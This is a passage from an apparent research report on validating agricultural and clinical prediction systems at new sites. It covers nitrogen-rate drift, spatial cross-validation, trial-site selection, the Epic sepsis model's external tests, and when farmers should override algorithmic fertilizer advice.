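The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the optimum can rise for 30 years while farmers still apply more than the optimum. But the rates from the 2014–2016 trials may now be too low. If the optimum kept rising by 2.7 kilograms a year, it would be about 30 kilograms higher by 2026, which is roughly the size of the proposed cut. A farmer who took 12 to 16% off an optimum calculated from those trials could end up about twice as far below the current optimum as intended.

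The studies disagree about how much farmers lose from a cut. In Palmero and colleagues' trials, the yield-maximizing rate was on average 18 kilograms above the most profitable one, compared with 3 in Baum and colleagues' study. With a gap of only 3 kilograms, the first and safest part of the reduction almost disappears. Palmero and colleagues estimate that a cut of about 29 kilograms lowers yields by 0.5 to 1.4%, and they cite Baum and colleagues' finding of a 3% loss for a cut of 29 kilograms. They describe the results as comparable, but a loss at least twice as large would matter to a farmer.

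The larger problem is that their intervals describe what researchers know about a field after the harvest. An interval of 81 kilograms implies a standard deviation of about 21 kilograms, while the standard deviation of the optima across all 49 trials was 83. Before the season, a farmer's uncertainty is much closer to 83. Palmero himself says in Purdue University's *Addressing nitrogen fertilizer uncertainties in corn production* (2026) that the optimum is "never constant" within the same field. The calculated risk therefore applies to someone who already knows roughly how that field will respond that year.

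### What retraining can fix

Retraining a model or formula on recent data can correct for drift, but it also brings in the weather of those recent years. Suppose the regional optimum rises by d pounds a year and varies around that trend with a standard deviation of s, independently each year. If an adviser recommends the average optimum of the last n years, the expected squared error next season is

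s²(1 + 1/n) + d²(n + 1)²/4.

The s² term comes from next season's weather, and the s²/n term comes from past weather that the average hasn't smoothed out. The last term comes from the lag, because the average of the last n years describes conditions (n + 1)/2 years before next season. Baum and colleagues' estimate gives a d of 2.4 pounds an acre. The three Iowa means give an s of about 27.5, although three years are too few to estimate s well.

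| Years in the average | Lag behind the trend (lb/acre) | Typical error (lb/acre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 39 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 |
| 6 | 8 | 31 |
| 10 | 13 | 32 |
| 20 | 25 | 38 |
| 30 | 37 | 47 |

Using only last year's trials is about as inaccurate as averaging 20 years of them. The best window is about six years, but anything from three to ten works nearly as well. No window can reduce the error below 27.5 pounds, because retraining cannot predict next season's weather. Fitting a rising line to 30 years of data would reduce the error to about 29 pounds, provided the rise continued at the same pace. If there is no drift, as the Ohio trials suggest for that state, a plain 30-year average would do even better. These errors are only for the regional average, and individual fields differ from it by much more.

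It is hard to tell from a single update whether an adviser has corrected for drift or reacted to recent weather. Kaiser and Fernandez (2025), in *Updated Corn Nitrogen Rates*, report that adding trials from 2022 to 2024 raised Minnesota's suggested rates by about 10 pounds an acre. That could reflect a lasting rise in the nitrogen corn needs. But in Iowa, corn needed unusually high rates in 2024 and low rates in 2025, so if Minnesota had similar seasons, another year of data could reverse part of the increase.

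With more data, a model can also learn how the optimum depends on the weather, which would make a range like N-FACT's more accurate. The data must cover many seasons, no matter how many trials each season includes. Four years of Iowa trials contain only four examples of statewide weather, and the Ghanaian results show that differences between places can be an unreliable substitute for more seasons.

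Measurements can reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the fall of 2025, the Initiative measured the nitrogen left in the soil in 34 trials. *Residual Soil Nitrogen From Crop Year 2025*, by Cooper and Baum, explains that such tests can indicate whether the next crop will need more or less fertilizer than usual. Ferguson and colleagues report that sensing the crop during the season often works better than using a single equation for every field. By then, part of the season's weather is known, but a farmer who applied all the nitrogen in the fall can no longer reduce the rate.

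## How should a system be validated at a new site?

Developers should test a system on places that differ from its training sites about as much as the places it will serve. The people who adopt it should then keep comparing its output with outcomes at their own site. In the usual test, which is easier to pass, a developer trains the model on a random share of the records and reports how well it predicts the rest.

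### Why a random split can mislead

Places near each other tend to be alike, which statisticians call *spatial autocorrelation*. When a developer picks test fields at random, most of them lie close to training fields. A model can then score well just by identifying the neighbourhood, as the African maize models could by identifying the country, but this doesn't help it in a new region.

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) showed how large this effect can be. The researchers mapped forest biomass, the weight of the trees above ground, in five countries of central Africa. Foresters had measured 11.8 million trees there, providing biomass figures for about 60,000 squares one kilometre wide. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from 36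 satellite, climate and terrain measurements.

First they divided the squares at random into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. The R² was 0.53 and the typical error was 56.5 tonnes a hectare. Then they divided the same squares into 44 geographical clusters and predicted each cluster from the others. The R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes, not much better than the 82 tonnes from predicting the average everywhere.

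Ploton and colleagues also removed all training squares within a chosen distance of each test square. The R² was 0.50 with no gap, about 0.15 with a gap of 50 kilometres, and almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. A model given only the coordinates of each square did about as well at every distance as the model using satellite and climate data. Those data had mostly served to indicate each square's location, which could be predicted from them alone with a typical error of about 25 kilometres.

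### The case against spatial splits

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that holding out whole areas tests a map only where it is likely to be worst. To measure this bias, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, which let them calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They then drew 500 training samples in each of three ways and compared each test's estimate of the error with the real error.

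| Layout of the training squares | Random split | Spatial split |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | Nearly right | Too pessimistic |
| Scattered at random | Nearly right | Too pessimistic |
| Clustered | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |

Even with clustered samples, the random split gave an estimate closer to the truth than the spatial splits did. The "truth" here was a map produced by a model, so the experiment doesn't show much about how well satellites can measure real forest. It is still a fair comparison of validation methods, because each was tested on the same map.

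Wadoux and colleagues recommend instead drawing new places at random from the whole area that the map covers, measuring them, and comparing the results with the map's predictions. This gives an unbiased estimate of the average error, even when neighbouring places are alike. A farm advisory service could do the same by drawing farms at random from a list of all the farms it means to serve and running a small trial on each. However, the average error can be low even if the advice is bad in one district.

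### Matching the test to the sites the system will serve

The two results conflict much less when we consider where people will use the predictions. When training squares are scattered over the Amazon, nearly all the remaining squares are close to a training square, so a random split is a realistic test. The African forest inventories lie in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and a random split is far too easy a test for predictions in those gaps.

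In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) measure how far each place to be predicted lies from its nearest training point, then divide the training data so that the held-out points lie at similar distances from the remaining points. If the system will serve fields 5 kilometres from a trial, the test should involve gaps of about 5 kilometres. If it will serve a country 500 kilometres away, the developer should hold out whole regions.

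They repeated the Amazon experiment with two further layouts, including one where the model had to predict an entirely new region. Their method gave reliable estimates for every layout except that one. In the new region, every way of splitting the data, including the spatial split, overestimated how well the model would perform, because parts of the region were unlike anything in the training data. This case matters most when a system is moved to a new country, and splitting the existing data differently does not solve it.

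A developer can calculate how much a new site's measured features differ from the training data, and compare that with the differences between the training and test data. Sites within that range form the model's *area of applicability*. Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest making no accuracy claim for sites outside it. This check detects a covariate shift but can miss a response shift.

The choice of split can also change which model looks best. In Adjei's tests on African maize, the model that ranked eighth of nine under a random split ranked first when he held out whole countries. The differences were small and he had only five countries, so that model may not really be the best, but a developer who chose by the random split would have discarded it. In *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026), the model with the best score on its own training data was the worst of three spatial models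 when a whole region was missing. The choice of split did not affect the comparison between models in *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), which covers models of fine-particle air pollution, although holding out whole areas lowered one model's correlation with the measurements from 0.79 to 0.69.

### Leave-one-site-out validation, step by step

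When a system will go to places with no training data, the developer should hold out one whole site at a time:

1. Decide what counts as a site. If the system will move to new countries, the site to hold out is a country, because holding out one farm would leave its neighbours in the training data.
2. Remove every record from one site. This includes its influence on earlier steps, such as scaling the measurements, filling in missing values and choosing which inputs to use.
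3. Train the model on the remaining sites. If it has settings to tune, choose them by holding out sites within this group.
4. Apply the model to the missing site and score the result. For a fertilizer system the best score is regret, and it needs a simple rival, such as the average best rate from the other sites.
5. Put the site back and repeat with the next one.
6. Report the result for each site, with the number of records and the margin of error.

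Developers often skip the last step and publish only an average. A grower would want to know the regret at each site, because an average of $20 an acre could mean $20 at each of five sites, or $5 at four of them and $80 at the fifth.

A single figure also depends on how the developer combines the sites. Adjei's R² of −0.09 to −0.03 came from pooling the predictions for all five countries. Calculating R² for each country and taking the mean gave −0.63 to −0.47, with a standard deviation across countries of 0.32 to 0.70. Both results are correct, but they differ because R² compares the model's squared error with the variance of the yields, and pooling adds the large differences between countries to that variance. A typical error of 1,850 kilograms a hectare gives an R² of −0.03 against the pooled yields but −1.29 against Nigeria's yields, which vary less.

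A model with a negative R² may still have learned something, because R² compares it with the test country's average yield, which nobody would know in advance. In each of the five countries, Adjei's best models had smaller errors than a forecast of the average yield of the other four.

The number of sites limits what we can conclude from such a test. If a new site comes from the same population as the *n* sites already tested, the chance that the system will perform worse there than at any of them is about 1/(*n* + 1). With five countries that is one in six, even if each country supplied a thousand fields. Seasons need to be tested the same way, because Iowa's average optimum moved by 55 pounds in a single year and a test within one season would have missed that.

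### Choosing where to run new trials

Old data can't show how an untested kind of site will respond, so someone has to run new trials, usually in only a few places. Organizations often pick places where they expect success. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) instead bases the choice on the decisions that the trials should improve.

Suppose a planner must decide at every site *i* whether to introduce a programme. Its benefit there is τᵢ, which nobody knows, and its cost is cᵢ. The planner can run trials at a small set of sites, A. After the trials, the planner updates the expected benefit everywhere and introduces the programme wherever that exceeds the cost. The best set of trial sites is the one that

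maximizes E[ Σᵢ max(0, E(τᵢ | results from A) − cᵢ) ].

The planner wants to choose the trials that will lead to the most valuable set of decisions across all sites, including those without a trial.

Suppose there are four districts of equal size and enough money for one trial, which will reveal the exact effect of fertilizer. In the first district, everyone already knows that fertilizer pays. The second and third have the same soil, and fertilizer is equally likely to gain or lose 0.3 tonnes a hectare after costs, with the same result in both. The fourth is unlike the others, and fertilizer there will gain or lose 0.4 tonnes a hectare.

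| Trial in | What the result can change | Expected gain, summed over districts (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| First district | Nothing | 0 |
| Second or third | Two decisions | ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3 |
| Fourth | One decision | ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 |

The second or third district is the best choice for a trial because each resembles many other sites where the decision is still open. That resemblance matters more than the fourth district's greater uncertainty or the first district's potential to produce the most impressive result.

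Gechter and colleagues applied this method to a programme that teaches migrant workers in South Asia to send money home by phone. An earlier trial had succeeded on a route between Dhaka and a poor, distant district, where cheap transfers were especially valuable. Under their method, the best choice for the next trial in Bangladesh was a more typical route. They also asked how many sites a fixed budget should cover. Adding sites gives more information about how places differ, but leaves a smaller sample at each. The expected benefit began to fall at five or six sites in Bangladesh and at three in Pakistan.

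The gains look large. In Bangladesh, the worst pair of sites gave only 13% of the benefit of the best pair. But these are simulations that used the same model of migrants' behaviour to help choose the sites and to evaluate them, which strongly favoured the method. Randomly chosen sites did poorly partly because Gechter and colleagues paired them with a crude rule that introduced the programme either everywhere or nowhere.

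That method needs a list of the sites that will eventually get the programme. Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, considers a planner who lacks such a list but can say how the eventual sites might differ from the candidates, for instance by being poorer. The planner also sets a limit, ρ, on how large the difference could be. The method then chooses K trial sites to

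minimize, over A, the maximum over Q of W(Q, A).

Q is any population of sites within the limit. W is the *Wasserstein distance*, used much as in Adjaho and Christensen's method. It measures how far, on average, the trial sites' features would have to move to match those of Q. The planner therefore picks the trial sites closest to the least favourable population.

Suppose five candidate districts get 400, 500, 600, 700 and 800 millimetres of rain, and there is money for one trial. If the advice will serve these same districts, the 600-millimetre district is the best site, because its rainfall differs from that of the five by only 120 millimetres on average. If the advice might instead serve five districts that are all drier by the same amount, up to 200 millimetres, that average difference could reach 200. For a trial in the 500-millimetre district, it would never exceed 140. Choosing the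 500-millimetre district therefore raises the average difference by 20 millimetres if rainfall is unchanged, but lowers it by 60 in the worst case.

Bouyamourn tested the method on data from an experiment with smaller classes in 75 Tennessee schools. He used it to choose from 40 of the schools, then altered the data to make the other 35 more disadvantaged. With a shift of two standard deviations, its estimate of the benefit was off by 2.2 test-score points on average, while the five rival methods were off by 4.2 to 7.3. With no shift, one rival did slightly better.

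Bouyamourn gave the method the true direction of the shift, which no real planner would know. He acknowledges this advantage and calls for tests in which the direction is wrong. Even with the right direction, the error can be large. In a second test, on loans to Moroccan villages, a moderate shift turned an average gain in profit into a loss of 723 dirhams a year. The method's error was 2,181 dirhams, the smallest of any method but three times the size of the effect.

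Choosing sites better also cannot remove all of the error. Bouyamourn proves that the error depends on the distance between sites in measured features plus a term for unmeasured ones, and the planner can reduce only the first. If two regions differ in a sulphur deficiency that nobody has tested for, trials at sites with the right rainfall won't reveal it.

### What hospitals learned from a sepsis model

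Hospitals offer a second body of evidence, because hundreds of them in the United States adopted the same program, the Epic Sepsis Model. The model, which the medical-records company Epic Systems released in 2018, repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it. That test and several later ones found that the model was poor at telling patients with sepsis from the rest.

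The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined independent results for more than 900,000 cases and got 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between those results, so the average is a poor guide to the model's performance at any one hospital. One weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection.

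In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
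| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the second version did better at every one. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the new model and how much from the tuning, because no site used the new model without tuning.

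The second row gives the strongest reason to test locally. A hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's alert threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases, and staff would see nothing wrong on the screen. The last row covers patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. The model gives no reliable score at that point. When these patients are included, the Michigan threshold caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

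The model did better at hospitals where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a hospital stay. If so, part of the difference in performance between sites is due to covariate shift, which a hospital could anticipate from its own mix of patients.

The evaluation method can affect a system's measured performance more than the site does. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned second version of the sepsis model at three hospitals around Boston without showing its scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated from each patient's highest score, with six false alerts for each true one. When each hour's score was judged on whether it predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC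 fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. It fell to 0.53 in a simulation that silenced further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do.

The second set of figures is closer to what a nurse experiences when responding to each alert. In the four-system study, the AUROC for individual predictions over 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85. The difference may come from how the studies compared patients rather than from local tuning. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, whereas Wong and colleagues appear to have pooled all hours. Since most sepsis begins soon after arrival, a model can probably score higher on a pooled test by recognizing new arrivals.

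### Recurring local validation

In 2023 Alexey Youssef and colleagues proposed *recurring local validation*, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it, then repeats the test regularly for as long as the model is in use, rather than relying on a successful test elsewhere alone. The thresholds above support testing locally before use, and the drift in farm advice supports repeating the test. Outside tests still help hospitals decide which products to try locally, since no hospital can try them all.

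The most obvious objection to local validation is its cost. A hospital must store the scores, decide which patients really had sepsis, and pay someone to analyse the results. Physician review is the most trusted way to identify cases, but it is slow. Wong and colleagues used automatic criteria instead, and each health system ran the same analysis without sharing patient records. Smaller hospitals could save money by borrowing such a protocol. However, the criteria count a patient as a case only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated.

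Small samples are harder to fix. At the Boston hospitals, 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 admissions a month would see about 33 cases a month. If the model caught 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 43% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the hospital would need about 385 cases from before the change and as many from after it, which is nearly a year of data each time. Differences between monthly results at a hospital of that size would therefore be mostly noise. Partial pooling with similar hospitals would make the estimates more stable, but it would also hide a hospital that really is different.

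The third objection is that using a model changes the outcomes that people later judge it by. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis without an alert. If early treatment prevents five of those cases, the records will show 15 correct alerts instead of 20, understating the model's accuracy. Alerts can also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. If this causes five such patients to meet the automatic definition of sepsis, the records will show 25 correct alerts instead of 20, overstating the model's accuracy.

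Wong and colleagues raise the second possibility for their own results. They found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, but this is only mildly reassuring because the old version had already been sending alerts, and the effects of the two versions' alerts could cancel out. The comparison between versions may also favour the new one, because its alerts reached the staff while the old version ran in the background.

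Running a model silently, as the Boston hospitals did, avoids the problem only until the hospital switches the alerts on. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

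## When should a farmer override the recommendation?

A farmer should *override* a recommendation, or depart from it, when they know something important about the field that the program leaves out. They should also rely more on their own judgment when the field is less like the places where developers built the program. In studies outside farming, overrides have often made results worse on average, but some people and some kinds of decisions benefit from them.

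### How much weight the farmer's estimate deserves

Let a be the algorithm's estimate of the best nitrogen rate for a field and h the farmer's own. The farmer can choose a rate between the two:

rate = wh + (1 − w)a.

The weight w is 0 if the farmer follows the program exactly and 1 if the farmer ignores it. Let σa and σh be the typical errors of the two estimates. If both sets of errors average zero and are independent of each other, the expected squared error of the chosen rate is

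w²σh² + (1 − w)²σa².

This is smallest where wσh² = (1 − w)σa², which gives

w = σa² / (σa² + σh²).

The formula has the same form as partial pooling, with the program's estimate in place of the regional mean. The table applies it to a farmer whose typical error is 50 pounds an acre.

| | Near the training sites | Far from them |
|---|---|---|
| Program's typical error (lb/acre) | 30 | 80 |
| Weight on the farmer's estimate | 0.26 | 0.72 |
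| Best rate if the program recommends 180 and the farmer favours 140 | 169 | 151 |
| Typical error of the combined rate (lb/acre) | 26 | 42 |

Even near the training sites, the farmer's less accurate estimate should get a weight of 0.26. Far from them it should get most of the weight, although the farmer knows no more than before. Keeping the weight at 0.26 in the distant region would give a typical error of 60 pounds instead of 42.

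Small disagreements are rarely worth acting on. On the report's example field, missing the optimum by 9 pounds costs about a dollar an acre. The ideal adjustment reaches 9 pounds when the two estimates differ by 34 pounds near the training sites, or by 13 pounds far from them.

A developer can estimate σa for a new region by holding out whole regions in testing. The farmer's error is harder to estimate, and 50 pounds may be too low. In the 49 Corn Belt trials, farmers' usual rates had a typical error of about 75 pounds an acre. Using 75 pounds instead of 50 lowers the weights to 0.14 and 0.53.

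### Shared errors and biased farmers

The farmer and the program often make the same mistake. Neither can foresee a wet June, for example. If the two sets of errors have a covariance of c, the best weight becomes

w = (σa² − c) / (σa² + σh² − 2c).

If the year's weather is the only source of error shared by the farmer's estimate and the recommendation, and it shifts the optimum by 27.5 pounds, as in the Iowa trials, the covariance is 27.5², or about 756. The weight on the farmer's estimate then falls from 0.26 to 0.08 near the training sites and rises from 0.72 to 0.76 far from them. Shared errors shift weight towards the more accurate estimate because the other adds less independent information.

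Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study someone who doesn't know how good the AI's predictions are, as is usual for a farmer in a new region. A person who knew this could benefit from any information in the prediction that they did not already have. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of a benefit only under stricter conditions. These are met if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are unrelated to the person's or tend to go the opposite way. If the errors tend to go the same way, the AI must be more informative or the person less accurate.

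On forecasting and social-science questions, Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction. Asking the model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it. Farm programs may behave differently, since a formula based on leaf colour is unlikely to reproduce a farmer's misconceptions. But a language model that repeats the local advisory service's documents to a farmer who already follows them would probably repeat some of the farmer's misconceptions too.

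People who don't account for the information they share with an AI can end up worse off with good advice than with none. Suppose a soil test shows plenty of nitrate, so a program lowers its recommendation by 30 pounds. A farmer who takes off another 30 pounds because of the same test has counted the nitrate twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. When little of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the advice helps even someone who makes the mistake. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a strong one helps. With high overlap, the person would do better to ignore the AI or follow it completely. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has measured the overlap for farmers.

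Bias in the farmer's estimates also lowers their weight. If they are on average 40 pounds too high, the denominator increases by 40², and the weights become 0.18 and 0.61. A farmer or adviser who knows about the bias can subtract it first, which restores the original weights. But if the program is also 40 pounds too high, no weighting of the two can correct the error, and only local trials would reveal it.

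### What farmers know that models lack

Kenyan farmers' choices about hybrid maize suggest that they know a good deal about their own returns. The seed had raised yields and profits by 40 to 100% on research stations, yet many farmers did not plant it. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, Suri (2009) followed households across maize-growing Kenya from 1996 to 2004 and estimated how much each would gain from the seed. The average gross return was 60%, but some farmers could have gained 150% and many would have gained nothing or lost.

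A small group of farmers had the highest potential returns from hybrids but never planted them. They lived far from seed and fertilizer dealers, and the cost of getting supplies used up much of the gain. A larger group had lower but still high returns and planted hybrids every season. A third group gained almost nothing after costs and switched in and out of hybrids. A program that recommended hybrids to everyone would have been wrong about the third group. It would have been right about the seed's yield for the first group, but a closer dealer would have helped those farmers more than the advice.

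Suri's model assumes that farmers know their returns, so the study is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The assumption is reasonable here, since about 90% of the households had tried hybrids, first using them an average of 19 years earlier. It would be much less reasonable for a new product. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. Suri found average returns of 50 to 100% with an ordinary regression and close to zero when comparing the same households over time.

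Roepke quotes the Iowa agronomist Michael Castellano as saying that Midwestern farmers noticed the rising nitrogen optimum before researchers did. The rates that Iowa farmers report in surveys have also risen in recent decades. This fits Castellano's remark but does not prove that farmers detected the change, because those who habitually applied too much would also seem to have anticipated it once the optimum rose. The surveys also concern a statewide trend, so they offer little support for a farmer who insists that one field needs more nitrogen than the field next to it.

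Farmers' most useful private knowledge is probably mundane, such as where the manure went last fall, which corner floods and whether the planter skipped a row. A program can't adjust for these facts unless someone enters them.

### Freedom to ignore the advice in Mexico

Designers may worry that farmers who are free to depart from advice will ignore it. Corral, Giné and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption*, tested this with 678 maize farmers in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. They randomly assigned the farmers to five groups in 2015. The comparison group received soil results and general recommendations only a year later. The other four groups received fertilizer recommendations and visits from advisers:

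| Recommendation based on | Grant of 2,000 pesos (about $150) |
|---|---|
| The farmer's own plot | For recommended inputs only |
| The average for a cluster of nearby farms | For recommended inputs only |
| The average for a cluster of nearby farms | For any inputs the dealer sold |
| The average for a cluster of nearby farms | None |

In J-PAL's *Encouraging Technology Adoption in Agriculture through Recommendations and In-Kind Transfers*, farmers who could spend a grant on any input adopted the recommended practices at the same rate as farmers who had to follow the recommendations or give up the grant. Two years after the programme ended, farmers with a free choice were using 0.45 more of the recommended practices than those with the restricted grant, and 0.79 more than the comparison group. They were also more likely to remember the recommendations and trust the people who gave them,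 perhaps because they had to think about what to buy.

This is good evidence that offering a choice need not reduce compliance. It does not show that farmers choose well when they depart from the advice, because Corral and colleagues compared whole groups, not the results of individual overrides. Lasting use of the practices does not prove that they were profitable either. Farmers with grants harvested 12 to 17% more than the comparison group despite a drought, but their profits did not clearly rise.

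The trial also comes close to a clean comparison of tailored and general advice, which the African trials lacked. Most soil variation, including 89% of the variation in nitrogen, was between farms in the same cluster, so a cluster average missed most of what a plot test could detect. Yet recommendations for individual plots did not improve adoption, yields or profits. Cost may explain this, because farmers had to spend more of their own money to follow plot-level advice. If one plot lacks 20 kilograms of phosphorus and its neighbour has 20 kilograms too much, their average shows no shortage, but the first farmer would have to buy 20 kilograms to follow plot-level advice.

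### Extra nitrogen as insurance

Before the Mexican trial, farmers used 77% more urea than the recommendations called for. A common explanation is that farmers apply extra nitrogen as insurance against a shortage, which makes sense up to a point. Suppose a farmer's estimate of the optimum has a typical error of 50 pounds an acre, and that fields with different optima have the same yield curve as the example field, shifted left or right. Since a shortfall costs more than an equal excess, the most profitable plan is to add about 20 pounds an acre to the estimate, which raises average profit by about $2.75 an acre.

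However, some recommendations already include this insurance. An MRTN rate is based on average profits across trials, so the trials where a low rate caused a heavy loss raise the recommendation. A farmer who adds another 20 pounds loses about $2.25 an acre on average, nearly all of what the first 20 gained. That loss is too small to notice in a single harvest, which helps explain why the habit persists. Much of the extra nitrogen may end up in the water.

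Insurance cannot fully explain what the Mexican farmers did. They used only 28% of the recommended potassium chloride, and someone insuring against shortages would hardly have used so little. Habit is a better explanation, as it was for the Malawian farmers who kept buying the familiar package. *Appropriate Technology Use and Autonomy*, a later version of the Mexican study, reports that the programme reduced total fertilizer use without lowering yields, so much of the excess was probably waste.

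### Overrides in shops and courts

Field studies outside farming can measure the effect of overrides more directly. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), merchants at a car parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. The merchants' judgment may have helped with growing products because the tool had less relevant sales history for them, which would fit the weighting formula.

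A later trial at a chain selling spare parts had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profitability was 4.92% higher than with full automation. A farm program could similarly let the farmer correct the expected yield or the manure record, then recalculate the rate. It seems sensible to have the farmer supply the facts and the program do the arithmetic. But the two trials did not directly compare changing an input with changing a decision, so something else may explain the different results.

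Bail decisions provide the most detailed evidence on who overrides well. In a large city in the eastern United States, judges see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separated skill from leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, if a judge released 80% of defendants, the paper compared those decisions with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as safest.

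Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from the records of more lenient judges. They could do this because judges in the city receive cases almost at random. They found that overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ten percent of judges beat the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

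Skilled and less skilled judges had similar years of experience and overrode about equally often, for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges were skilled. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a violent crime while on release. A farmer who raises the rate on every field because one turned yellow last year may be making the same mistake.

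Sales forecasters have a mixed record too. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Manual adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. The study found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked.

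None of the people in these studies were farmers. A farmer may know a field better than a judge can know a defendant after a short hearing, but has only one or two harvests a year to learn from. The studies give us reason to doubt that experience alone makes someone good at overriding recommendations, but we can't use them to estimate what share of farmers would do better than a fertilizer program.

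### Why people use private knowledge badly

Even people with useful private information tend to apply it to the wrong cases. In the experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. They tended to give its predictions the same weight whether or not they knew something it had left out, so they followed it too closely when their information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This raised their errors by 20 to 61%.

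A farmer with ten fields could make the same mistake by taking 10 pounds off every recommendation. If only one field received manure that the program doesn't account for, the farmer should make a large cut there and leave the other nine alone.

Overconfidence is another reason people underuse AI advice. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy rather than because they distrusted the AI. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with its predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

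This arrangement is risky in a new region because it depends on the AI's confidence being justified. The crop-mapping model's confidence, for example, stayed fairly high even when images from the wrong season had ruined its map. If a fertilizer program were equally overconfident far from its training sites, it would make decisions that should have been left to the farmer.

Seeing an algorithm fail can also make people trust it too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes early experiments in which people discounted an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperformed the human alternative. One bad harvest is poor grounds for a farmer to abandon a program, since even the best nitrogen tools regularly miss by 60 pounds an acre.

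### Designing for useful overrides

A recommendation should come with a range that widens where the program has less evidence. N-FACT, the Iowa tool, already gives a range of rates. The developer also needs to check in the farmer's region that the range contains the true optimum as often as it should, so that the farmer can decide how much to trust the range.

The program should also list the facts it used. In a second experiment, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found that showing people which features the algorithm considered reduced their errors by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined them. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced errors by 34%. A fertilizer program could display "previous crop, soil nitrate, planting date", followed by the question "Is there anything important about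 this field that is missing?"

It helps if the advisory service asks for the farmer's planned rate before showing the recommendation. After enough trials, the service can compare the plans and recommendations with the measured optimum and estimate the errors and covariance that the weighting formula needs. It can also test whether adding the farmers' plans to the recommendations improves predictions of the optimum. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) made a similar comparison between people and image-recognition models and found that each had information the other lacked.

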